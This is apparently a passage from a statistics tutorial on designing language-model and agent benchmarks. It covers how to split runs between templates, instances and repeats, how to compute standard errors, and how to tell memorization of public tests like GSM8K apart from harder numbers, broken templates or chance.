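A tester who can run an agent 2,000 times could use 20 templates with 100 instances each, 2,000 templates with one instance each, or 100 instances run 20 times each. These designs take the same computing time, but some give much more precise scores than others. The tester can use generalizability theory to predict the precision of each design from a small trial.

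### Dividing up the variation in scores

*How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026), a tutorial on using language models to rate language learners' responses, describes two stages. A *generalizability study* estimates how much each source contributes to the variation in scores. A *decision study* then uses those estimates to predict how dependable the scores would be under other designs.

The invented figures below show how much each source might contribute in the calendar test, where a pass scores 1 and a failure scores 0.

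| Source | Example | Variance |
|---|---|---|
| Agents | One agent is better at scheduling overall | 0.020 |
| Templates | Room clashes are harder for every agent | 0.040 |
| Instances of a template | One calendar is harder than its siblings for every agent | 0.015 |
| Agent × template | One agent is unusually good with rooms | 0.025 |
| Agent × instance | One agent stumbles on a calendar that others find easy | 0.020 |
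| Repeated runs | An agent passes a calendar once and then fails it | 0.120 |

If all agents take the same instances, only the last three sources can put them in the wrong order. As with whole forms, an absolute score must also allow for unusually hard or easy templates and instances. With *k* templates, *n* instances of each and *r* runs of each instance, the error variances are

ranking: σ²(agent × template)/*k* + σ²(agent × instance)/*kn* + σ²(runs)/*knr*

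absolute: the ranking error + σ²(templates)/*k* + σ²(instances)/*kn*.

The next table applies these formulas to four ways of spending 200 runs. The errors are standard deviations in percentage points.

| Templates | Instances of each | Runs of each | Ranking error | Absolute error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 | 10 | 5.3 | 7.5 |
| 20 | 10 | 1 | 4.4 | 6.3 |
| 100 | 2 | 1 | 3.1 | 3.8 |
| 200 | 1 | 1 | 2.9 | 3.3 |

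Adding templates reduces every term in both formulas, while running the same instance more times reduces only one term. Peh and colleagues note that performance tests of people also need many tasks to give a dependable score, because a person's score depends heavily on which tasks they happen to get.

The tester also has to decide whether the templates are *random* or *fixed*. Random templates are a sample from a larger set that the tester wants to draw conclusions about. *On the Dependability and Feasibility of Layperson Ratings of Divergent Thinking*, a study of creativity tests, similarly treats its raters as a sample from an unlimited pool. If a company cares only about the 20 kinds of calendar problem in its test, the templates are fixed, and differences between them no longer count as error.

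### 100 templates with 20 instances each

Enevoldsen and colleagues measured this for their school mathematics problems in 15 languages. Let *q* be a model's success rate on all the instances that one template can produce. A single random instance then has variance *q*(1 − *q*), and the average of *n* instances has variance *q*(1 − *q*)/*n*. Because *q* also differs from template to template, the variance per template is

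σ²(template) + mean of *q*(1 − *q*) / *n*.

Dividing this by the number of templates and taking the square root gives the standard error of the model's score. This is an absolute error because it includes the variation in how hard the templates are.

With 100 templates and 20 instances of each, the standard error for one model in one language was 2.29 percentage points. Because 93% of the variance lay between templates, extra instances helped little. Going from 5 to 10 instances per template reduced the standard error by 6%, and going from 10 to 20 reduced it by another 3%. Adding more instances beyond 20 could reduce it by at most 3.4%. Halving the standard error would take about 400 templates.

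Working backward from these figures, σ²(template) is about 0.049, which means that a model's success rate varied between templates with a standard deviation of 22 points. The mean of *q*(1 − *q*) is about 0.073. It would be 0.25 if the models solved half of every template's instances, so they tended to solve either most of a template's instances or few of them. The same two numbers predict the standard error of other designs with 2,000 runs:

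| Templates | Instances of each | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 100 | 5.0 |
| 100 | 20 | 2.3 |
| 400 | 5 | 1.3 |
| 2,000 | 1 | 0.8 |

The last two rows assume that new templates differ from one another as much as the existing ones do. If an author instead writes 300 rewordings of the first 100, the standard error will stay close to 2.3 points.

A tester who treats the 2,000 answers as independent would report a standard error of 0.8 points instead of 2.3. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, warns of the same mistake with reading tests that ask several questions about each passage. On one such test, the correct standard error was three times the naive one. For a claim about only these 100 templates, the standard error is about 0.6 points, so 0.8 is wrong in that case too.

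Ranking the models took far fewer templates. Scores on ten templates ranked them in nearly the same order as scores on all 100, with a rank correlation of 0.96, even though each ten-template score had a standard error of 7.3 points. The rankings agreed partly because every model was tested on the same ten templates, and partly because the models ranged from about one billion to 70 billion parameters, which made them easy to rank. Ten templates might not be enough to rank leading models of similar ability. The correlation is also somewhat inflated because the ten templates were among the 100.

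A very small sample can be worse than none. Enevoldsen and colleagues predicted each model's score in a language from its results in other languages, with an average error of 6.0 points. Adding results from one template in that language raised the error to 8.4 points. It took five templates to improve on the original prediction, and ten reduced the error to 4.2 points.

### When extra instances are worth running

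If templates cost nothing to write, the best design would always be one instance of each. But each template needs an author, an answer key and a round of checking, and Enevoldsen and colleagues relied on 24 volunteers to translate and review theirs. Survey statisticians face the same choice when they decide how many towns to visit and how many households to interview in each. For a given budget, the most precise design has

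*n* = √[(cost of a template / cost of a run) × (mean of *q*(1 − *q*) / σ²(template))]

instances of each template. In the mathematics test, the second ratio is about 1.5. If writing and checking a template costs $200 and a run costs $2, the best number of instances is about 12. The exact number matters little. A budget of $20,000 gives a standard error of 2.6 points with 5 instances per template and 2.5 points with either 12 or 20. With only one, it rises to 3.5 points.

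A tester comparing many agents should run fewer instances per template, because each template is written once but every agent's runs cost money. With ten agents, each instance costs $20 and the best number of instances per template falls to about four.

Extra instances help somewhat even when templates are the main limit. With only the original question from each of the 100 templates, the standard error was 3.35 points. Enevoldsen and colleagues estimate that matching the precision of 100 templates with 20 instances each would take about 213 original questions.

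They also point out that their result depends on the generator, which changes names, numbers and surface details. If it also changed the structure of the problems, for instance by adding a step to some of them, more of the variance would lie between instances and extra instances would help more. If half of the between-template variance moved to the instances, going from 5 to 20 instances per template would reduce the standard error by 18%, compared with 9% for the present generator. But instances of one template would no longer be equally hard, so it would be harder to compare two agents tested on different instances.

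### Giving every agent the same seeds

A tester can avoid that problem by giving all agents the same seeds, and therefore the same instances. If agents A and B take the same *n* independently drawn instances, the variance of the difference between their average scores is

[Var(A) + Var(B) − 2 Cov(A, B)] / *n*.

If the two agents tend to fail on the same instances, the covariance is positive and the estimated difference between them is more precise. The covariance term disappears when each agent gets different instances, because their forms are then only randomly parallel.

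*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) compared more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that the variance of the paired difference is usually about as large as the variance of one model's score, which is what the formula gives when the two models' results have a correlation of one half. Suppose model A succeeds on 70% of 200 calendars and model B on 65%. The standard error of the difference is 4.7 points if they take different calendars, but 3.3 points if they take the same ones and their results have that correlation. Using the same calendars therefore reduces the standard error as much as doubling the number of calendars would. Even so, the five-point lead is only 1.5 standard errors, so it could still be due to chance.

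If the test has several instances of each template, the tester should calculate the difference between A and B on each template, then base the standard error on how much those differences vary across templates. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) extends the paired test to more than two agents with repeated-measures analysis of variance, a standard method for comparing several results from the same subjects.

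When two agents are compared on the same instances, most of the gain in precision may come from sharing templates rather than seeds. With the invented variances for the calendar test, and 20 templates of ten instances each, the standard error of the difference between two agents is 6.2 points if they take the same instances, 6.4 points if they take different instances of the same templates, and 9.0 points if they take different templates. Shared seeds matter more when instances of a template differ widely in difficulty, as they did for the kidney-stone question in the British medical exam.

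Giving two agents the same seed doesn't always keep conditions equal for the whole run. If the environment draws more random numbers as the agents work, for example to determine whether a colleague accepts a new meeting time, agents that act in a different order will get different replies. The generator can prevent this by setting in advance each colleague's response to each possible time.

### Why repeated runs can't replace new instances

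Running an agent again on the same instances shows how consistent it is, but not how it would do on others. Wang gives the example of two models that each always give the same answer to a given question. On 100 true-or-false questions, one gets 50 right and the other 52. Repeating the test gives the same scores, but on another 100 questions of the same kind, each score could easily change by five, so the two-point difference doesn't show that the second model is better. Wang criticizes Terminal-Bench, a test of agents that work through a command line, for basing its confidence intervals only on the variation between runs.

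Miller calculates how much repeating questions can reduce the variance in a model's average score, assuming its success rates on different questions are spread evenly between 0 and 1. With one run per question, one third of the variance comes from the choice of questions and two thirds from chance within each run. Running every question four times halves the variance, and no number of repeats can reduce it by more than two thirds. Running four times as many questions once each takes the same number of runs but reduces the variance by three quarters, because adding questions reduces both sources of variance.

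Repeated runs are more useful for comparing two models on a fixed set of questions. Wang found that in paired comparisons, random variation in a model's answers to the same question usually adds more error than the choice of questions. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, a typical paired comparison can detect a difference of about 8 points with one answer per question, and 2 to 4 points after averaging many answers. Averaging therefore helps when it is hard to write more questions. With a generator, though, new instances reduce both kinds of error, so repetition is mainly useful for measuring consistency or when each environment is hard to set up.

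### More tasks on agent leaderboards

Some errors remain no matter how many tasks a test has. In *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026) applied generalizability theory to results from nine agent benchmarks, covering 54 models and 13 *scaffolds*, the software that turns a model into an agent. These benchmarks have fixed tasks, and the analysis does not separate templates from instances.

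The table shows the reliability of the rankings on four of the benchmarks, where 1 would mean a ranking without error.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Ranking agents | Ranking models | Ranking models, unlimited tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CORE-Bench Hard (reproducing research results) | 45 | 0.97 | 0.84 | 0.89 |
| τ-bench Airline (customer service) | 50 | 0.94 | 0.57 | 0.67 |
| GAIA (general assistance) | 165 | 0.99 | 0.32 | 0.33 |
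| Online-Mind2Web (using websites) | 300 | 0.97 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

All nine benchmarks ranked complete agents reliably, but most ranked the models inside them much less reliably. Unlimited tasks of the same kind would have raised the reliability of the model rankings by no more than 0.10, because some models do better with one scaffold and others with another. With *s* scaffolds, this adds σ²(model × scaffold)/*s* to the ranking error, and adding tasks does not reduce that term.

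A company choosing an agent to manage its calendars can therefore ignore this term, because it will use the model and scaffold together. A tester who wants to say which model is best at scheduling needs to run each model with several scaffolds, because another hundred calendar templates won't make up for testing only one scaffold.

The individual figures are uncertain because each benchmark had only two or three scaffolds. For Online-Mind2Web, the estimated agreement between the model rankings from two scaffolds was 0.15, with a 95% interval from almost 0 to 0.58. A low figure doesn't necessarily mean a benchmark is badly made, since the models may be close in ability.

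Spreading the tasks over more kinds of work improved the reliability of model rankings more than adding tasks of one kind. Hardy and colleagues project that, with the same total number of tasks, reliability would be about 0.44 with one benchmark and 0.75 with all nine. When they drew random subsets, fifteen tasks from each benchmark gave nearly the same overall ranking as the full set, with a rank correlation of 0.93, at 82% lower cost. But the subset's top model matched the full set's only 83% of the time, so a subset that ranks models well overall may still misidentify the best one.

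Absolute scores were less reliable than rankings on every benchmark, and on several their reliability stayed near zero even with more tasks. Hardy and colleagues conclude that none of these benchmarks supports reliable absolute scores for the models. This matters to anyone setting a threshold, such as a minimum success rate a model must reach before a company may use it.

### Planning the test from a trial

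To estimate the variances, a tester can give several agents the same trial templates, with at least two instances of each, and run some instances more than once. Hardy and colleagues explain that without the repeated runs, the tester can't tell whether an agent has trouble with a particular task or did badly on that run by chance.

A trial with few agents may give very uncertain estimates, however many runs it has. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) scored 60,112 responses to test whether safety results hold when models work inside different scaffolds, but it covered only six models and four benchmarks. Its estimate of the reliability of a combined safety score was 0.25, with a 95% interval from 0 to 0.88.

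Comparing two particular agents doesn't require an estimate of how much agents vary in general. The tester only needs *V*, the variance of the difference between their scores from one template to the next. Miller gives a formula for the number of questions needed to detect a difference of a given size. Applied to templates, it becomes

*k* = 7.85 × *V* / δ²,

where δ is the smallest difference that the tester wants to detect. The factor 7.85 gives an 80% chance of detecting a difference of that size, and a 5% chance of a false alarm if the agents are equally good.

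In the calendar example, with ten instances of each template, *V* is 0.078. Detecting a difference of 10 percentage points between the agents would take about 61 templates, and detecting one of 5 points would take about 245. With 20 templates, the agents would have to differ by more than 17 points for the difference to be detectable.

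## Comparing a public test with generated versions of it

The most common check for memorization compares a public test with generated versions of its questions. The tester turns each public question into a template, generates *variants* with new names and numbers, and scores a model on both sets. If the model solves 84% of the public questions and 74% of the variants, the tester attributes the ten-point gap to memorization. This conclusion is correct only if the variants are as hard as the public questions and the gap is too large to be due to chance. Researchers have argued since 2024 about whether both conditions hold, mostly over one set of school mathematics problems.

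### GSM-Symbolic and its 25 models

GSM8K, a collection of more than 8,000 short arithmetic problems released in 2021, became a standard test for language models. In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) turned 100 GSM8K test questions into templates and generated 50 variants of each. They sorted the variants into 50 sets, each with one variant of every question, and tested 21 open models and four from OpenAI on these sets.

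Scores differed between sets, by more than 12 points between the best and worst sets for Gemma2-9B. Most models did better on the public questions than on the average set. Phi-2 fell from 53.0% on the public questions to 41.4% on the variants, and Gemma2-9B fell from 87.0% to 79.1%. GPT-4o barely changed, from 95.0% to 94.9%. Changing only the names had less effect than changing the numbers.

Mirzadeh and colleagues suggested contamination as one explanation for the lower scores. Changing the names and numbers in a question does not change the steps needed to solve it, so they also hypothesized that the models were not capable of genuine logical reasoning and were reproducing steps from their training data.

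Another experiment in the paper produced much larger drops in accuracy. It added an irrelevant remark to each question, for example that five of the kiwis someone picked were smaller than average, and many models subtracted the five. GPT-4o solved only 63.1% of these questions. The errors show a real weakness, but they reveal little about memorization, because the remark adds a trap that the public question did not contain.

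### How much scores vary by chance

*Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models* (ICLR Blogposts, 2025) reanalyzed the published scores. If a model has the same chance *p* of solving any question, its scores on sets of 100 questions have a standard deviation of √(*p*(1 − *p*)/100). For Gemma2-9B, *p* is 79%, so the standard deviation is 4.1 percentage points. The best and worst of 50 sets would then typically differ by about 18 points, so a gap of a little more than 12 points is not surprising.

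The observed gap is smaller than this because all 50 sets use the same templates. A template that a model always solves, or never solves, adds nothing to the variation between sets. For Gemma2-9B, the standard deviation between sets was 3.0 points.

In a later version of their paper, Mirzadeh and colleagues reply that a true reasoner would either always or never solve a given question, whatever names it used, so chance should have little effect on its scores. They also point out that scores varied when only the names changed, which arithmetic mistakes can't explain. The two sides disagree about what counts as reasoning. Whichever side is right, the variation doesn't help a tester detect memorization, because a model that makes occasional mistakes would also show it on unpublished questions.

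### Whether the drop is larger than chance

The drop in the average score is better evidence than the variation, but its significance depends on how uncertain the public score is. Gemma2-9B scored 7.9 points higher on the public questions than on the variants. There are three ways to judge that difference:

- Mirzadeh and colleagues tested whether the average of the 50 sets differed from the public score, treating the public score as exact. The standard error is then only 0.4 points, so the drop is almost 19 standard errors.
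- The ICLR Blogposts analysis treated the public score as the result of 100 independent questions. The standard error is 4.1 points, and the drop is 1.9 standard errors, just short of significance.
- If the public questions are simply one more draw from the templates, their score should look like that of a 51st set. The standard deviation between sets is 3.0 points, and the drop is 2.6 times as large.

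The first method overstates the evidence because the public questions are a single set of 100 whose numbers may happen to be easy. The second understates it because it doesn't account for the shared templates. The third fits the question best, though it still assumes that the original numbers could have come from the template.

With the second method, only four of the 25 models' scores changed significantly. Gemma-7b, Phi-2 and Mistral-7b-instruct-v0.1 did worse on the variants, and Llama3-8b did better. Mirzadeh and colleagues concede that their results are not significant under these assumptions.

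Two of those four results are doubtful for another reason. In the published scores, five base models, including Gemma-7b and Llama3-8b, have exactly the same average and standard deviation on the variants as their instruction-tuned versions, which suggests a copying error. Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, ran both models again. Gemma-7b's score fell by 0.3 points instead of 24.4, and Llama3-8b's fell by 7.6 instead of rising by 13.6.

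### A template that could not produce its own question

One of the public questions is about toys. A woman has 31 building blocks, 8 stuffed animals and 9 stacking rings, and a tube of bouncy balls brings the total to 62. The model must find the number of balls. ICLR Blogposts compared these values with the ranges in the published template:

| Quantity | Public question | Range in the template |
|---|---|---|
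| Building blocks | 31 | 5–100 |
| Stuffed animals | 8 | 5–100 |
| Stacking rings | 9 | 5–100 |
| Total | 62 | 100–500 |
| Bouncy balls (the answer) | 14 | 85–200 |

The template can never produce the public question, because every variant it generates has a larger total and a larger answer.

The post estimates the effect by measuring how often two models made mistakes in plain addition as the numbers grew, then calculating each model's chance of getting all three sums in the toy question right. For Phi-3.5-mini, the chance was 82.1% with the published ranges and 86.6% with ranges that contain the original values. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, it was 98.2% and 99.0%. If other templates have the same fault, larger numbers could account for most of a 5-point drop in the first model and almost none in the second.

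Długosz and colleagues print an answer in which such a mistake combines with others. In one variant the woman has 71 blocks, 47 animals and 30 rings, and 238 toys in total. Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.1 added the first three numbers and got 158 instead of 148. It then subtracted 238 from 158, got −80, and wrote that the problem was faulty.

Mirzadeh and colleagues defend their wider number ranges by noting that they needed them to get enough valid variants, and that Gemma2-9B and a larger Phi model were almost perfect at adding numbers of up to four digits. They also found that 98.9% of the equations in Gemma2-9b-it's solutions were correct on GSM8K and 98.3% on the variants. This small difference compounds because a solution needs several equations. With four per solution, the chance that all are correct is 95.7% on GSM8K and 93.4% on the variants, a gap of 2.3 points. Arithmetic errors could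 therefore explain part, but not all, of this model's reported drop of 7.9 points.

### An intercept for every template

Długosz and colleagues tested 20 of the open models again and analyzed the results with a *mixed-effects model*. This is a regression that separates the effect under study, here the switch from public questions to variants, from differences between the questions themselves. It works with *odds*, the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. If *P* is the chance of a correct answer on template *t*, the regression is

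ln(*P*/(1 − *P*)) = β₀ + β₁*V* + *u*ₜ.

*V* is 0 for a public question and 1 for a variant. The term *u*ₜ, the *random intercept*, is the template's own easiness, and the regression assumes these values are normally distributed. Without this term, the analysis would treat 50 variants of one easy question as 50 independent successes. The coefficient β₁ measures the change from public question to variant on the same template, and e^β₁ is the *odds ratio*. An odds ratio of 0.5 halves the odds of success, which would lower a model's chance of success from 80% on a public question to 67% on its variants, but only from 99% to 98%.

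To measure the uncertainty, the team refitted the regression 2,000 times for each model, each time on 100 templates drawn at random from the original 100, with repeats allowed. Performance changed significantly for eight of the 20 models, all for the worse. After a correction for running 20 tests, only phi-2's decline was still significant.

The other models may also have been affected. All but one of the 20 models scored lower on the variants, and the average drop across all 20 was 5.3 points. For Gemma-2-27b-it, the odds ratio was 0.58, with a 95% interval from 0.14 to 1.81. If that model had a 90% chance of answering a public question correctly, this interval would put its chance on a variant between 56% and 94%. Generating more variants would hardly narrow the interval, because most of the uncertainty comes from having only 100 public questions.

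Długosz and colleagues also found that, across the dataset, the variants contain larger numbers than the public questions. They measured the size of a question's numbers by adding their base-10 logarithms, which gives 5.1 for the public toy question and 7.4 for the variant that Mistral failed. When they added this measure to the regression, the effect of the variants was no longer significant for four of the eight models.

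| Model | Public | Variants | Odds ratio | Odds ratio, allowing for number size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| phi-2 | 60.0% | 39.7% | 0.23 | 0.31 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 87.0% | 79.4% | 0.33 | 0.59 (not significant) |
| gemma-2b | 19.0% | 12.0% | 0.42 | 0.49 (not significant) |
| gemma-2-9b | 69.0% | 61.1% | 0.43 | 0.40 |
| Mathstral-7B | 82.0% | 75.1% | 0.47 | 0.49 |
| Llama-3-8B | 55.0% | 47.4% | 0.49 | 0.45 |
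| gemma-7b-it | 31.0% | 22.8% | 0.50 | 0.58 (not significant) |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.1 | 36.0% | 27.5% | 0.50 | 0.66 (not significant) |

An effect can lose statistical significance after controlling for number size, even if number size explains only a small part of it. On the logarithmic scale of the regression, number size accounts for about half of the effect in Phi-3.5-mini and 40% in Mistral, but only about a fifth in gemma-2b and gemma-7b-it. The effects in those two models were close to the significance threshold, so a small change made them non-significant.

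The team then asked the eight models to answer in other formats. When phi-2 wrote a short Python program for each question instead of calculating in words, it scored 63.0% on the public questions and 66.6% on the variants, so its 20-point drop disappeared. Weak arithmetic could explain the original drop, since Python does the arithmetic in the new format. But writing a program also gives the model less opportunity to repeat a solution it memorized in words, so the result doesn't rule out memorization. The drops in gemma-2-9b and Mathstral appeared only with the original format, and Długosz and colleagues attribute them to patterns learned in training. Some of the drops would probably have shrunk anyway, because the team picked these eight models for their significant drops in the first experiment.

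### A smaller penalty in newer models

Enevoldsen and colleagues made a much larger comparison, using templates in 15 languages. Across 705 combinations of model and language, accuracy was 3.14 points lower on the variants than on the original questions. Using a mixed-effects model, they estimated the drop at 0.297 on the log-odds scale, enough to lower a success rate of 80% to about 75%.

Memorization is hard to square with the differences between languages. English had the smallest penalty, 1.7 points (95% interval −0.6 to 4.0), and Russian had the largest, 5.5 points. The English questions have been public since 2021, while the team translated them into the other languages itself and replaced names and currencies with local ones. If models had memorized the wording of the public test, the penalty should be largest in English. Models could still have learned the answers in English and used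 them in Russian, but that wouldn't explain why the penalty is larger in Russian.

The team made sure that every template could reproduce its original question, but the team's regression has no term for the size of the numbers and assumes the same penalty for every template. All the models and languages share the same 100 original questions. If those happen to have convenient numbers, nearly every model will do slightly better on them, and testing more models and languages won't remove the effect.

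### Contest problems and the all-or-nothing score

School problems are now too easy to reveal much about strong models, so *VAR-MATH* (Yao, Cheng and Tan, 2025) used American mathematics contests from 2023, 2024 and 2025. It has templates for 86 of the 100 problems, with up to five generated variants of each. Models trained with reinforcement learning appeared to do very badly, with average declines of 47.9%, 58.8% and 72.9% on the three contests.

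Those figures come from a strict score, which counts a problem as solved only if the model solves all its variants. The public score has no such requirement. A model with an independent 80% chance on every question, public or generated, would score 80% on the public test and only 33% on five variants under the strict rule. The average over variants is the fair comparison, and it gives much smaller drops. These are the results for the 2025 contest:

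| Model | Public problems | Average over variants | All variants correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini-high | 93.4% | 87.0% | 76.7% |
| Qwen3-235B | 82.6% | 75.7% | 61.6% |
| SEED-THINK-v1.6 | 81.7% | 75.3% | 58.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 81.5% | 75.2% | 61.3% |
| Qwen2.5-MATH-7B | 4.8% | 3.2% | 0.0% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 3.5% | 2.8% | 0.0% |

The last two models date from 2024, so they can't have memorized problems from 2025. Yao and colleagues still list relative drops of 34.2% and 21.2% in these models' average scores. The drops are only 1.6 and 0.7 percentage points, which could easily be chance on 30 problems.

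The four strong models each lost 6 to 7 points on the variants. They may have trained on the contest, but the variants may also be slightly harder. For example, one public problem asks for the value of 2³ − 1³ + 4³ − 3³ + ... + 18³ − 17³. Its template lets the larger number in the last pair range from 18 to 38, so the public problem is at the easiest end of the range.

Another template has a constant answer, like the GRE map question. It varies the slopes of two lines, but the angle between them is always 45 degrees, so a model that has memorized the public answer will get every variant right.

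### Automatic variants and fictitious facts

Writing templates by hand limits how many questions a tester can use. *RE-IMAGINE* (Xu, Lawrence and colleagues, 2025) automates the work with a system that represents a question as a short program, changes the program, and runs it to get the new answer. A language model puts the more complicated changes into words. At the first of two levels of variation, the system replaces the numbers or adds irrelevant information. At the second, it adds a new assumption or condition that the model being tested has to take into account.

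Xu and colleagues report that scores fell on the variants in every model family they tested, and fell further at the second level. They infer that the models relied partly on recall. But the second level makes the problem harder by adding steps, which would lower scores even without memorization. Only the variants with new numbers directly test for memorization.

For GSM8K, another language model wrote the programs, and Xu and colleagues kept those that gave the right answer to the public question. A wrong program can pass this check by coincidence. For example, if the public question uses the numbers 4 and 2, subtracting and dividing both give 2, but if a variant uses 9 and 3, they give 6 and 3. The answer key for the variants would be wrong, and models would lose points for correct answers. The team reviewed 50 variants of each type by hand, which should catch such errors if they are common.

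Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2026), in *MemoReason*, studied facts instead of arithmetic. They took the introductions of 100 Wikipedia articles on famous subjects, such as the Apollo program, and wrote 12 questions about each. They then made ten fictitious versions of each text by replacing the people, places, dates and numbers with invented ones. The new numbers had to stay close to the old ones and keep events in the right order, so they should not make the fictitious texts harder.

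All nine models did significantly worse on the fictitious versions of reasoning questions whose answers changed with the text. They included Claude Sonnet 4.6, so the effect is not limited to small or old models. But when models got a fictitious question wrong, they rarely gave the real-world answer, which is the mistake simple recall would have produced.

Familiarity with the subject is a better explanation. GPT-OSS-20B lost 7.0 points both on the reasoning questions and on questions whose answers the text states outright. The invented names seem to make the text harder to use even when no reasoning is needed. Replacing real company names in an office environment with made-up ones could similarly lower the score of an agent that has never seen the test.

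None of these studies includes the strongest models of late 2026, so the size of the penalty for them is unknown.

### What a drop can mean

Each explanation for a drop predicts something else that the tester can look for:

| Explanation | What else to expect | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Memorization | Models trained before publication show no such drop | Test older models on both versions |
| Harder numbers | The drop is largest where the numbers are largest | Match the sizes, or give the model a calculator |
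| Broken templates | Good models fail the same variants and agree on the "wrong" answer | Solve a sample of variants independently |
| Unfamiliar content | New names alone lower the score | Change names and numbers separately |
| Chance | The public score is within the range of the generated sets | Treat the public questions as one more set |

Several of these can be true at once, so finding one cause doesn't exclude the others.

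### A design that separates the explanations

The comparison is easiest when a generator produced the public test, as with WorkBench's office tasks. Running the same program with new seeds gives variants that are as hard as the public tasks on average, so a larger drop in score on the variants than chance would explain would be good evidence that the model had learned something specific to the public tasks.

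For a handwritten test, the tester has to create that equality. Each range should contain the original value, preferably near the middle, and the original numbers should be typical in size for the variants. The answers should differ between variants. A separate set of variants should keep the original numbers and change only the names, so the tester can measure the effect of unfamiliar content on its own.

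Even carefully generated variants may differ from the handwritten questions in unnoticed ways. Testing models trained before the questions were published can reveal such differences, because those models can't have memorized the answers. Suppose a new model solves 84% of the public questions and 74% of the variants, while an older one solves 66% and 60%. On the log-odds scale, the new model's score drops by 0.61 and the older one's by 0.26. If the older model's drop shows how much harder the variants are, the new model would have scored about 79% on the public questions without memorization. The estimated benefit of memorization is then 5 points, rather than the full 10-point difference between the new model's two scores.

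With several models in each group, the tester can estimate this in one regression:

ln(*P*/(1 − *P*)) = *a*ₘ + β₁*V* + β₂*VE* + β₃*S* + *u*ₜ + *w*ₜ*V*.

Here *a*ₘ is model *m*'s ability, *E* is 1 for models trained after publication and 0 for the others, and *S* is the size of the numbers. The term *w*ₜ lets the drop vary between templates, which a random intercept alone cannot do. The coefficient β₂ is the extra drop in the models that could have seen the test, and a clearly negative value is evidence of memorization.

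This comparison needs many public questions. If the two public scores in the example come from 100 questions and have standard errors of 3 and 3.5 points, the extra drop is only 1.3 standard errors. Detecting it reliably with just these two models would take about 460 questions.

Older models are usually weaker too, which may make them worse at handling large numbers or strange names. The comparison works best for recent tests, where models from just before and just after publication have similar abilities. For other tests, the tester can write new questions in the style of the public ones, keep them private, and generate variants of those too. If the new model's score also drops between the private questions and their variants, memorization can't be the cause.

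If a model's score doesn't drop on the new variants, that is weaker evidence against memorization than it seems, because practice on the same templates raises scores on both the public questions and the variants.

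## Experiments in which the leak is known

A tester who compares a public test with generated variants usually has to guess whether the model saw the public questions in training. Researchers can instead train a model on those questions and measure what it gains. Studies of students provide similar evidence when researchers know, or can work out, who saw which questions. Both kinds of study can help show how different a new instance must be before knowledge of an old one stops helping.

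### Models trained on the test on purpose

Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *The Emperor's New Clothes in Benchmarking?*, leaked five public tests to ten open models with 3 to 34 billion parameters. They started with 14 models and dropped four that showed signs of having already seen one of the tests. They trained copies of the other ten on each test in two ways. In the mild version, they mixed the test questions with 20,000 ordinary training examples, as in an accidental leak. In the intensive version, they trained only on the test, going through it three times, as a developer might do to cheat.

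Intensive training on RepliQA, a set of questions about fictional people and places, raised Yi-1.5-34B's score by 92.9 percentage points but Falcon3-10B's by only 1.9.

Sun and colleagues also altered the tests in 20 ways and measured the fidelity and resistance of each alteration. *Fidelity* is the share of questions on which a clean model gets the same result, right or wrong, before and after the alteration. *Resistance* is the share of altered questions on which a model gets the same result before and after the leak. The table shows some averages for MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, with the intensive leak.

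| Change to the test | Fidelity | Resistance |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 85.2% |
| Typing errors | 92.7% | 85.4% |
| Synonyms | 93.5% | 85.9% |
| Translation into Chinese | 76.1% | 85.5% |
| Six kinds of rewording combined | 68.6% | 88.9% |
| New questions in a similar style | 69.6% | 89.3% |
| New questions analyzing the same concepts | 66.6% | 96.4% |

Small edits barely helped. Some heavier rewordings raised resistance significantly on some tests, but none did so on all five. New questions written by a language model gave the most protection, but on about a third of them, clean models got a different result than on the originals. Some were much harder than the originals. One original question asks what hydrochloric acid and sodium hydroxide produce, and its replacement asks how this reaction compares with other reactions between acids and bases. Rewording could also make the original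 answer wrong, as when it added "in the United States" to a question about the age at which people can vote.

None of the 20 alterations draws new numbers from a template, so the study doesn't test generated instances directly. Its fidelity measure would also be too strict for generated instances, because a low score can come from chance as well as from a change in difficulty. A model with an independent 80% chance of solving any instance of a template would get the same result on two equally hard instances only 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²).

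Resistance has a similar problem because it counts every changed result, including those that got worse. On the unaltered MMLU questions, the intensive leak changed 14.8% of results but raised average accuracy by only 8.8 points. About 11.8% of the answers must have gone from wrong to right and 3.0% from right to wrong. The comparison models also had no extra training, so some of the changes may come from practice with the subject or the format, which training on other questions could also have provided.

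RepliQA shows recall more clearly, because a model can't work out facts about fictional people. The clean models answered almost none of the questions correctly. After the intensive leak, 40% of results changed on the original questions, 31% when synonyms replaced some words, and 4% when the questions were in Chinese. Apparently the models could seldom use in Chinese the facts they had learned in English. On MMLU, translation made almost no difference to resistance, so a change that blocks recall on one test may not protect another.

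### Rewards that should have taught nothing

In 2025, several research groups reported that reinforcement learning improved the mathematical performance of Qwen2.5 models even when the rewards were random. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, suspected that the models had already seen MATH-500, the set of 500 problems used to test them.

Given the first 60% of each problem's text, Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed the rest word for word in 54.6% of cases and gave the correct answer to 53.6% of the incomplete problems. For Llama3.1-8B, the figures were 3.8% and 2.4%. Neither model completed any problems from LiveMathBench, a set released after the Qwen model. Similarly, on an American contest, the Qwen model completed 6 of 30 problems from 2024 and none of 30 from 2025.

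This is strong evidence of a leak, though Wu and colleagues inferred the leak from the completions rather than planting it. To find out whether it explained the effect of random rewards, they wrote RandomCalculation, which generates arithmetic expressions with 1 to 20 steps from whole numbers up to 100 and their fractions, squares and cubes. They trained the Qwen model on 700 expressions of a given length and tested it on another 300. The model improved steadily with correct rewards. Random rewards gave small, unstable gains on five-step expressions, and these gains mostly disappeared on ten-step expressions.

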